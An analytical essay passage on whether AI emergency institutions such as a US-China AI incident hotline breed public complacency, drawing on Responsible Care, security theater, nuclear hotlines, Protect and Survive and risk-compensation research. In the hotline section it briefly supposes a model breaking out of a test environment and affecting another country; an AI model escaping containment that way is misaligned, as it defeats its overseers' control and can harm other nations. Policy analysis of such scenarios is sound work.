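The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a better test than any single disaster, because researchers could measure its effect on several kinds of harm. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 as a set of codes containing more than a hundred management practices on pollution, accidents and emergency response. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

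King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions that American factories must report every year, and gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. They then compared the emissions of each of 3,606 plants with those expected from a plant of its size and line of business.

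The firms that joined the programme were dirtier than their peers beforehand and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, about 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms is 0.8, and it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up. Members may also have reported their 1990 emissions more honestly than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

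One of King and Lenox's results is evidence against the idea that Responsible Care reassured everyone. After 1990, non-members' emissions improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' improvement hardly sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined, which would mean that a symbol can reassure people about its holders while making them more suspicious of everyone else.

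Two later papers found that the programme increased slow harm from pollution but reduced acute harm from accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every hundred plants.

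The accident figure depends heavily on the method. It rests on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affects accidents only by pushing firms into the programme. That is debatable, since a firm under pressure over pollution may overhaul its plants generally. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per hundred plants, which would be about 15% of the same baseline.

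Even with the smaller number, this is what critics of AI emergency institutions fear. A visible programme reduced newsworthy harm while harm that builds up over time got worse. But complacency is only one possible reason. Managers with limited budgets may have focused on preventing explosions because explosions destroy an industry's reputation. Membership may also have protected polluters from outside pressure, which would be closer to Edelman's theory. The estimates fit all of these explanations.

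*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) provides some evidence of how investors responded to Responsible Care. When a chemical plant has an accident, investors often sell shares in other companies in the same industry. Those companies lost about 0.3% of their share price after an average accident before Bhopal, about 1.1% after Bhopal, and a negligible amount once Responsible Care began. The improvement came from accidents at member companies. Barnett and King also tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded, but time since the disaster did not explain the change.

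Accidents did fall, so investors had some reason to be calmer. They may also have expected politicians and neighbours to react less when an accident happened. Much of an accident's cost to the rest of an industry comes from new regulation and public anger, so this expectation could also explain the smaller loss.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the critical findings later helped to reform the programme. Outside auditors began to certify members in 2005, but Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification did not change the rate at which members' emissions declined. The industry still presents the programme as a reason for lighter regulation. In 2024 the American Chemistry Council, as the trade association now calls itself, praised it for "eliminating the need for unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden".

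### Security theater, and when it might be justified

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, coined the term security theater in *Beyond Fear* (2003). Schneier describes security as both a reality and a feeling. The reality depends on how likely an attack is and how well a measure works against it, while the feeling depends on how people react to the danger and to the measure. Either can change without the other. Vivid and unusual dangers tend to frighten people more than common ones, which creates demand for measures that address the feeling.

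Airport screening is the usual example of security theater. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of about 95%. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The government replaced the acting head of the screening agency within days. After another round of tests in 2017, ABC reported a failure rate of around 80%.

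The seventy attempts, made by people who know the system, don't measure how many attackers never tried because they expected a search. Screeners also found 2,653 firearms in carry-on bags in 2015, often because the owner had forgotten the gun was there. On this evidence, checkpoints catch careless people much more reliably than prepared ones. That is useful, but it isn't what most passengers would expect. In a 2012 Gallup poll, 54% of Americans rated the agency's work as good or excellent.

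Schneier later defended some security theater. In a 2007 essay, he described hospitals that put electronic bracelets on newborns, which set off an alarm if someone carries the baby out of the ward. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States over 22 years. With roughly four million births a year, the risk was about one in 375,000. The bracelets can't reduce such a small risk by much, but parents' fear was far greater than the danger, and the bracelets were a cheap way to reduce it. Schneier thought theater was usually not worthwhile and made sense only in cases like this one, where people feel much less safe than they are.

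The bracelets suggest that false reassurance can make people's view of a risk more accurate. Suppose people act as though an AI disaster had a 10% chance of happening when the true chance is 2%. A new emergency body lowers the true chance to 1.8%, and people now act as though it were 3%. The reassurance is false by definition, because their worry has fallen by 7 points and the risk by only 0.2, but their estimate is now closer to the truth. One has to know how worried people were to begin with before calling such a change harmful.

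Infant abductions can be counted, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether reassurance makes public fear more or less accurate. Schneier's defense of security theater is weakest for slow harm. If people already worry too little about a gradual loss of human influence, calming them further makes their view of the risk less accurate.

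### Telling an empty body from a thin one

These cases suggest four things to check about an emergency body. The first is whether its staff and equipment are ready today, since the barge in Alaska was unloaded when it was needed. The second is its authority, since Responsible Care had no penalties. The third is whether it runs exercises, since a drill on a winter night would have revealed the problem with the barge, while a plan for summer daylight did not. The fourth is its record of use, since only that record distinguished the unused pay plans from the others, which looked the same on paper.

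| What to check | Sign of an empty body | Sign of a thin but real one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A name on an organisation chart | Two people and a working phone, day and night |
| Authority | Officials need permission before they can say or do anything | A duty officer may wake a minister or speak for the government |
| Exercises | None, or only in easy conditions and with plenty of notice | Surprise drills that turn up faults, which someone then fixes |
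| Record of use | Silence when there was a clear occasion to act | Some use, even if late or clumsy |

Chatham House, a London policy institute, similarly recommends that governments prepare for an AI crisis by establishing emergency powers with predefined triggers and running regular scenario exercises to build "muscle memory".

An emergency institution's size is a poor guide to its usefulness, because a small office that can reach the right person at three in the morning may help more than a large one that can't. The authority an institution needs depends on its job. A regulator may need the power to fine companies, but a hotline only needs someone at each end who can speak for their government.

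A body created for rare events may go unused for years only because nothing has happened, so disuse is evidence against it only if it had an occasion to act. Unused preparations can also turn out to be valuable. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before the politics allowed governments to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A critic who had inspected the draft in the meantime could easily have dismissed it as a fantasy document.

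### The US-China hotlines

American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts in several crises, despite the hotlines between the two governments. The United States and China opened a line between their capitals in 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

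The U.S.-China hotlines have one reported success. In late 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming and that he would call ahead if one were. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, cites this as a use of the military line. Ruhl also notes that most crisis calls are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotlines, so the public record may understate what they do.

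Measured against the four checks, the military hotline is limited but real. The equipment exists and people have used it, but its weak point is authority. Chinese officers seem unable or unwilling to talk in a crisis before their political leaders have decided on a position, and Beijing sometimes refuses contact to show displeasure. More staff or better phones wouldn't solve either problem.

The unanswered calls don't appear to have reassured anybody. They made the news, American officials complained publicly, and President Biden made restoring military contacts a main aim of his November 2023 summit with Xi. When a hotline fails, the officials who tried to use it notice, often several times over the years, while a spill plan can go untested until there is a spill. Ruhl takes the ignored calls as a reason to work harder on building a shared habit of using hotlines, but a sceptic could take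 them as evidence that the next call will be ignored too.

The 2026 AI channel can't pass any of the four checks yet, and its staffing and triggers were still unpublished eight weeks after its announcement. Washington and Moscow, by comparison, had their hotline working ten weeks after signing the 1963 agreement, and its operators then exchanged test messages every hour. The AI channel has a harder task because officials must first agree on what an AI incident is.

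It would be unfair to call the channel empty when it may be unfinished. A named office on each side, a test message and a joint exercise would count in its favour. The strongest evidence would be a message the next time a model breaks out of a test environment and affects the other country. If the channel is open and neither government uses it after such an incident, it will be reasonable to call it symbolic. Governments may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but then the public will be unable to judge how much to trust the channel.

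### How little anyone knows about public belief

The first step of the complacency claim is that people notice an institution and feel reassured. The best evidence for this step comes from investors, who rewarded announcements of plans that companies never used. Unlike most people, investors have a reason to follow such news, and share prices record their reactions within days. There is much less evidence about ordinary citizens. Edelman inferred their beliefs from their silence, and Clarke relied mostly on documents that organisations wrote for them. Gallup did poll the public, but its results can't show whether people trusted the screening agency because they had seen its checkpoints or because there had been no recent plane bombings.

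There is even less evidence that people extend their confidence from acute harms to slow ones. Westphal and Zajac found that use of one empty remedy was associated with less use of another, but both remedies addressed the same worry, that managers were serving themselves. In the chemical industry, pollution got worse while accidents became rarer, but none of these researchers asked people who lived near the plants whether Responsible Care had made them less worried about either.

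According to King and Lenox, the chemical industry's own polls from around 1990 showed that people who lived within a few miles of a plant could tell one company from another, while the rest of the public judged the industry as a whole. If people are equally vague about AI, many who hear of an incident hotline may assume that it covers far more than incidents. For the same reason, a single unanswered call could reduce the public's trust in every AI institution.

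## The nuclear precedent: public calm after 1963 and public alarm after 1980

The public's reaction to emergency measures has a much longer record for nuclear weapons than for AI. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and within a few years Americans had largely stopped naming nuclear war among the country's main problems. In 1980 the British government published advice on surviving a nuclear attack, and fear and protest grew. Critics of AI emergency institutions can cite the calm after 1963 as evidence of false reassurance, while defenders can cite the alarm after 1980 as evidence that emergency measures don't always reassure people.

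### 1963: the hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The teletype link opened on 30 August, and the US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September.

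The treaty addressed a harm that people already felt. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) recounts that American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen, killing at least one. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone, had begun to appear in American wheat and milk. In 1960 thousands attended a New York rally held by the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned against testing. In July 1963, as American negotiators prepared to leave for Moscow, Harris (1963) reported broad but wary approval for a ban in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*.

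Concern then fell steeply. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons.

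The weapons programmes continued after the 1963 test ban treaty. According to Boyer, the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them with weapons fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It also developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads. The Washington journalist I. F. Stone wrote in 1963 that "peace has broken out", but in a 1970 essay for The New York Review of Books he called the treaty the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion".

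Some of the relief was warranted. Fallout was a slow harm that built up in soil, food and bone, and the treaty greatly reduced it. Relief about nuclear war is harder to justify, but Boyer doesn't dismiss it entirely. The danger depends on how many weapons exist and how likely governments are to use them, and that likelihood may well have fallen as relations between the superpowers eased. If people were falsely reassured, it was because a measure against a slow harm calmed them about a sudden one, which is the reverse of what critics of AI institutions fear.

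The polls are also weaker evidence than they look. Respondents ranked problems, so the polls measure attention better than fear. Someone could have been as afraid of nuclear war in 1965 as in 1959 and still ranked another problem first. The two polls were also taken six years apart, with the Cuban crisis in between, so they can't show whether the fall began with the treaty or with the end of the crisis.

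### Why Americans stopped worrying

Boyer considers two popular explanations for why public worry faded and finds both insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought people deaden their feelings about a threat too large to face, a reaction he called psychic numbing. Others blamed the influence of the armed forces and their suppliers. But both had been present in the 1950s, when Americans worried a great deal, so neither can explain why the worry faded when it did.

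The end of visible fallout fits the timing better. Once testing moved underground, television had no new mushroom clouds to show and parents had less reason to worry about fallout in milk. Novelists and film-makers lost interest, which gave people still fewer reminders. Boyer also points to publicity for nuclear power and to the theory of deterrence. The theory held that each side's weapons would stop the other from using its own, which gave people a reason to think a growing arsenal might be safe.

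The Vietnam War explains much of the later silence about nuclear weapons. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, the ninth agenda item covered disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the rest of the agenda was about Vietnam. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% nuclear war. The war is less convincing as the original cause, because its major escalation came in February 1965, when the Student Peace Union had already been gone for most of a year. Some students did turn to Vietnam earlier, including a disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

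The civil rights movement also drew activists away, partly because its sit-ins and marches seemed to achieve more than SANE's newspaper advertisements. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the decade's leading radical student organisation, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared more about garbage collection than the arms race.

SDS also provides the best evidence that the treaty itself reassured people. In a 1963 manifesto, written soon after the treaty was announced, SDS cited the agreement and "other first-step efforts at curtailing the arms race" as signs that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid general nuclear war. Boyer shows that SDS trusted the administration's experts to manage that danger and chose to concentrate on American interventions abroad. This closely follows the early steps of the complacency claim, in which a group notices a measure,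 concludes that somebody is managing the danger and puts its effort elsewhere.

SDS may also have used the manifesto to justify a choice it had already made. Its members disliked SANE, which had excluded communists in 1960 and tightly controlled its student branch. The leaders of a radical organisation were hardly typical Americans, and most people who stopped worrying left no record of their reasons.

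### What other historians make of the decline

Boyer acknowledges that Lawrence Wittner and Charles DeBenedetti, both historians of the American peace movement, had already stressed continuity where he saw a sharp break. They saw a movement that continued while its organisations and tactics changed. This matters for the complacency claim because someone who stopped marching against the bomb to march against a war had not been reassured into complacency, although the campaign against the bomb still lost a member.

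In a later Peace Magazine essay, *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner agreed that the treaty and détente, the easing of superpower relations, had convinced many activists that the nuclear crisis was over. He added that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and went back to private life, a cause missing from Boyer's list. Exhaustion would have thinned the movement even if the Moscow talks had failed.

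Protest didn't collapse everywhere at once. Easter marches against nuclear weapons drew about 200,000 people in thirteen countries in 1962 and half a million in twenty countries by 1964. If the 1963 treaty had calmed people simply by existing, those marches should have shrunk. Britain's movement did fade in the mid-1960s, but there too protest against the Vietnam War overshadowed it.

Whether the calm did any harm depends on what a larger movement could have achieved. A ban on all tests had stalled mainly because Washington wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept, and such a treaty did not open for signature until 1996. American protesters might have pushed Washington to compromise, but they had no similar influence over Moscow. The partial treaty also took away their most popular argument, that fallout was poisoning milk. This is a drawback of solving the part of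 a problem that people can feel, though few parents would have wanted the fallout to continue for the sake of the campaign.

### Separating the hotline from the treaty

For AI, it would be more useful to know what effect the hotline had by itself, but that is almost impossible to determine. The governments signed the two agreements less than seven weeks apart, during the same thaw in relations, so any poll taken that autumn would have reflected the effects of both.

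Explanations from the time favour the treaty. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed the loss of public interest to the easing of the conflict over Cuba, the test ban and vague signs of better relations. Neither he nor Boyer listed the hotline as a cause. It may still have contributed to the general impression that the superpowers were being sensible, but unlike the treaty, it changed nothing in people's daily lives.

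The hotline and the treaty were also still in place in 1980, when fear of nuclear war returned. Whatever reassurance they had provided in 1963 did not survive the worsening of relations. Critics could reply that public calm had already wasted seventeen years, but they would then need to show that the hotline helped cause that calm.

The US-China channel on AI has the same problem, because the two governments announced it alongside a dialogue when their relations were friendlier.

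### 1980: Protect and Survive

British officials secretly devised the Protect and Survive campaign in the mid-1970s. It included a booklet, and short films to be shown only if an attack seemed inevitable. After the contents leaked to the press, the government put the booklet on sale in May 1980 for 50 pence. It told householders how to build a refuge inside their homes. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) likens the refuge, made from doors, suitcases and cushions, to a children's den.

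In February 1980 James Scott-Hopkins, a Conservative member of the European Parliament, said that releasing details of the government's booklet would cause "unwarranted panic". The historian and campaigner E. P. Thompson printed the remark at the front of his pamphlet *Protest and Survive* (1980), whose title parodied the booklet's.

Much of Thompson's pamphlet answers Michael Howard, a military historian at Oxford. Howard had written to The Times that American cruise missiles, which NATO planned to base in Britain, made it "highly possible" that the Soviet Union would strike the country first. He considered civil defence indispensable to deterrence because, without shelters, even a limited strike might cause so much political turmoil that Britain could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Thompson agreed that the missiles would attract an attack, but concluded that people would be safer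 without them. He argued that if shelters served to keep the population orderly between the first strike and the second, they protected a military strategy more than they protected people.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Britain's main anti-nuclear organisation, used the official advice as an argument against nuclear weapons. In the CND pamphlet *Civil Defence*, Philip Bolsover (1982) wrote that most people had treated the bomb as a cloud on the far horizon. He said the government was now admitting that millions would die, and advising the rest to take toys and a pack of cards into the shelter.

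Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary at the time, later called civil defence "the best thing the government did for CND". Kent was a partisan source, but William Whitelaw, the Home Secretary, privately expected a similar effect. In a February 1983 note quoted in Jacquelyn Arnold's 2014 doctoral thesis on British civil defence, he predicted that new civil defence rules would "enormously encourage CND". Many local councils refused to cooperate with civil defence planning, and by the time the rules passed later that year, 155 had declared themselves nuclear-free. *The Politics of the Unknown* (Laucht 2018) points out that some councils were also in dispute with the government over cuts to their powers and budgets.

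### Booklet or missiles?

CND's national membership rose from 4,267 in 1979 to 90,000 in 1984, according to Kate Hudson (2023), a former general secretary. The Independent reports more than 100,000 for 1984, a level Hudson dates to 1985. Hudson attributes the growth to the cruise missiles and doesn't mention the booklet.

The dates support Hudson. NATO decided to deploy the missiles in December 1979, before the booklet went on sale, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the same month. By April 1980, over 40% of people in a British poll expected a nuclear war within ten years. Arnold puts CND's national membership in 1980 at 9,000, about double the year before. If that figure is right, well over nine-tenths of the increase up to 1984 came after 1980, the year the booklet went on sale, while the missiles were on their way.

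Other countries provide a better test, because they faced the same missiles and international tension without Protect and Survive. Peace Magazine describes mass movements in the Netherlands, West Germany, Norway and Denmark, and attributes much of their growth to alarm at President Reagan's loose talk of nuclear war. Kent (1980) wrote in *The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament is alive and well and gaining members* that the British response to the missiles was still well below that of Holland and Belgium. So a large movement could form without a foolish government booklet, and even in countries where NATO planned to put no missiles, as in Norway and Denmark.

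The booklet probably still made some difference in Britain. In the same article, Kent attributed a steep rise in enquiries at CND's office to both the missiles and the publicity about civil defence. Johnes, in *Resist and Survive*, likewise argues that the booklet worsened fears the superpowers had already revived. It connected a remote danger to people's own homes, so even a family that had never thought about missile ranges could wonder whether to believe the Home Office.

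Membership is also a poor measure of wider public opinion. Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* collects polls on whether Britain should accept the weapons. Two of them used the same question, and opposition fell from 54% in January 1983 to 51% in late October, while CND was growing fast. The booklet could have helped persuade people who were already worried to join CND without worrying many others.

### What differed

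The test ban removed a harm that people felt, but Protect and Survive drew attention to one that nobody could remove. The booklet also asked people to imagine the disaster in their own homes, which the hotline never did. Imagining it can change people's views, at least briefly. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer doubts that the effect lasted.

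*Protect and Survive* also gave an organised opposition an easier target for ridicule than a teletype machine in the Pentagon. But opponents need more than a good target. CND had called civil defence a deception in 1961, and British Online Archives' *A Battleground of Facts* cites a CND pamphlet on the subject from 1963. CND still shrank, even though the government's household advice of 1963 and 1964 was much like the advice of 1980 and critics mocked it too.

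Adding that advice and an American booklet from 1961 gives a fuller comparison than two cases alone.

| Measure | Removed a harm people felt? | Asked people to picture an attack? | Superpower relations | Public concern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shelter booklet, 1961 | No | Yes | Getting worse | High, as it had been before |
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | No | No | Improving | Fell |
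| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, fallout | No | Improving | Fell |
| British household advice, 1963–64 | No | Yes | Improving | CND shrank |
| Protect and Survive, 1980 | No | Yes | Getting worse | Rose |

Only the state of superpower relations matches the outcome in every row. The American booklet came after the alarm had begun. President Kennedy had warned of nuclear war during the Berlin crisis, frightened people wrote in for advice, and the administration hurriedly printed 35 million copies. These cases suggest that public concern depended more on the international situation than on the type of emergency measure. However, five cases are too few to prove it, and the hotline and the test ban were part of the improvement in relations.

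The cases rule out the views that visible preparation always calms people and that it always alarms them. They can't show how much a particular measure contributed to any change in concern. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar countries that differed only in the measure, or survey the same people about their fears before and after they learned of it.

For AI, the comparison suggests caution about what a change in public mood proves. A channel between officials requires nothing of the public and may pass almost unnoticed, whereas a leaflet telling households how to manage for a week without AI services would be much closer to Protect and Survive. Critics can also change the outcome they predict. CND warned for two decades that civil defence would lull the British into accepting nuclear weapons, and in the early 1980s its warnings helped to make civil defence a reason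 to join the protest. If critics of AI hotlines persuade enough people that the hotlines offer little protection, the complacency they fear may never appear, and surveys will not be able to show whether it would have appeared without the criticism.

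## Risk compensation and moral hazard

The nuclear polls recorded people's worries, but people can feel calmer without changing their behaviour. Road safety offers better evidence about behaviour because researchers can count crashes. Since the 1970s, they have argued over risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Moral hazard, a related idea from insurance, means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

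Neither risk compensation nor moral hazard depends on a mistake. A driver who knows exactly how good the car's brakes are may still drive faster because of them. Similarly, people could take more risk because an AI emergency body exists, even if it reassured them no more than it should.

### How much of the benefit people give back

A short formula separates what a safety measure could achieve from what it does achieve:

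Net benefit = engineering benefit × (1 − s)

The engineering benefit is what the measure would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour, and s is the share of that benefit that riskier behaviour offsets. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, used an equivalent formula to sort the research on road safety.

Suppose a device would save 1,000 lives a year if everyone kept driving as before, and let s be the share of that benefit lost to riskier driving. If s is 0, the device saves all 1,000 lives. At 0.3 it saves 700 and is still well worth having. At 1 it saves nobody, and at 1.2 it causes 200 extra deaths a year. The share can also be negative, for instance if fastening a seat belt makes drivers more careful by reminding them that they might crash. Critics of safety measures often cite evidence that s is above 0 and then argue as if it were 1.

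Real safety measures fall all along this range. Evans puts the offset for the protective beams inside car doors close to 0, because most drivers don't know the beams are there. In an experiment by Evans and Herman on private roads, drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Stronger acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, which is an offset of 0.74.

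People's response to painted pedestrian crossings seems to have more than cancelled out their safety benefit. In a five-year comparison of 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the collision rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safe while drivers took no extra care, although collision counts can't show what the pedestrians were thinking.

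### The strong versions: Peltzman and Wilde

The economist Sam Peltzman made risk compensation famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). The American government had begun to require seat belts and other safety features in new cars in the late 1960s. Peltzman assumed that drivers can trade safety for what he called driving intensity, such as speed. A safer car makes driving fast less dangerous, so people do more of it. The theory doesn't predict how much more, but Peltzman concluded from the accident data that the offset was virtually complete, with fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians and cyclists.

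That conclusion has not held up. Leon Robertson reanalysed the data, found errors in them, and showed that Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that traces the history of risk compensation, says the 1975 results have since been proven wrong.

Gerald Wilde, a Canadian psychologist, went further in 1982 with a theory called risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a target level of risk, compare it with the risk they feel, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. When a road is made safer, for example, drivers feel less risk than their target and speed up. On this theory, s is about 1 in the long run for every measure except those that change the target itself, such as rewards for drivers who don't crash.

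Wilde's favourite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Many people expected many more deaths, but the number dropped sharply and then climbed back as drivers got used to the new side. This is good evidence that people take more care when they feel in danger, but much weaker evidence that they cancel out every improvement in safety. Road deaths have fallen for decades in many countries. Wilde could reply that the target level of risk must have fallen too, but nobody can measure the target separately, so the same reply could explain away almost any result.

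### Seat belts

If seat belts make drivers careless, some of the victims should be people outside the car, whom the belts can't protect. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), tested this with data from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In a typical year, about 35,000 car occupants and about 5,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died in traffic accidents.

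Cohen and Einav found that seat belt laws reduced deaths inside cars and didn't significantly change deaths outside them. The laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had already stopped for something else, and by about 22 points where police could stop a car for a missing belt alone. In a simple comparison, more people outside cars died in places where more drivers wore belts. This could reflect risk compensation, but drivers may also buckle up because their roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore removed lasting differences between states and used only the changes in belt use that came from new laws, whose timing depended mostly on legislative politics.

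Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. They trace the gap to the way the government had estimated belt use, so it isn't evidence that drivers offset the benefit by driving less carefully.

They also reported a result they couldn't explain. In one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars rose by almost 9% in states that went straight to strict enforcement, while deaths inside cars fell by about 6%. Applied to the national totals, those percentages would mean roughly 2,100 fewer deaths inside cars and 440 more outside, which would offset about a fifth of the gain. Even this result, the paper's strongest evidence of an offset, is far below the complete offset Peltzman reported.

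Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Strict laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and the main results again showed no change in deaths outside them. But when the researchers weighted states by population, three of four versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after states tightened enforcement. Belt laws may well produce a small offset, but they clearly save lives overall.

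### Helmets, masks and vaccines

The case against risk compensation among cyclists looks overwhelming if one only counts studies. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen didn't support the idea that helmets encourage risk-taking, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same British laboratory.

The count is less decisive than it looks, because 16 of the 23 studies relied on surveys or crash records. Such studies can find that helmeted cyclists drink less and break fewer traffic rules, but they don't show whether wearing a helmet changed anyone's behavior, since cautious people may be more likely to wear one. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, from Norway, cyclists used to helmets rode more slowly when they took them off. Esmaeilikia and colleagues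 don't count this as support for risk compensation, because the theory concerns people who start wearing a helmet. That seems too strict, since these cyclists did ride faster with a helmet on.

In a French trial reported in *Risk Compensation* (2012), Messiah and colleagues filmed 587 cyclists and found a modest effect among men only. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, while women rode at nearly the same speed either way. The researchers thought the difference in men's speeds was too small to cancel out the helmet's protection.

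In one of the two supportive studies, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The volunteers then played a computer game in which they inflated a balloon. Those in helmets took more risks, although a helmet offers no protection in such a game. If this finding is right, feeling safe from one danger can make people bolder about an unrelated one. The complacency claim requires a similar effect when it moves from acute harms to slow ones. But the study used a short laboratory task, and people are much less aware of a government office than of a helmet they are wearing.

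*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) examines reviews of helmets, circumcision and preventive drugs against HIV, and the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer. It finds no evidence in any of them that people took more risks on average. It also identifies six randomised trials of face masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks didn't reduce hand washing in any of the trials, and in two of them people with masks reported washing their hands more. The paper accepts that some individuals may compensate a little, but argues that the theory should no longer be used as an objection to public health measures.

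It may be too early to dismiss risk compensation. None of the mask trials was designed to test for it or measured whether people kept their distance. Some of the HIV trials compared the drug with a placebo. Volunteers in these trials didn't know which pill they were taking, so the two groups had no reason to behave differently, and the trials could miss what people do once they know they have protection.

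The Covid vaccine rollout let researchers observe people who knew they had been vaccinated. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* (Buckell, Jones and colleagues, 2023) followed 161,309 working-age adults and found no lasting change in their behaviour after their own first dose. *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19* (Desrichard, Moussaoui and Ofosu, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from a study of 765 British adults.

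Results were different in the United States, where Liu, Siegler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,403 adults four times for *The effect of COVID-19 vaccination on change in contact*. Contacts rose in both groups as the pandemic went on, but people who had just completed their vaccination added about two more daily contacts than those who remained unvaccinated. One purpose of vaccination was to let people see one another again, so it would be harsh to call this increase a failure of the vaccine.

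Buckell and colleagues also found that people in Britain became less cautious as vaccination spread through the population, even after allowing for changes in government rules. Vaccination is a closer comparison to an AI emergency body than seat belts are, because the body is supposed to protect a whole country. Liu and colleagues found no similar response to vaccination rates in people's home counties, so the effect may depend on the country or on how closely people follow the national figures.

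### Levees and banks

The best evidence for large offsets comes from places where people make long-term investments because they rely on someone else's protection. In the 1940s and 1950s, the geographer Gilbert White showed that people kept building on flood plains, and flood losses kept rising, while the US federal government spent heavily on flood control. Levees stop the small floods that would have discouraged building, so people build behind them, and a flood large enough to get over the levee destroys more.

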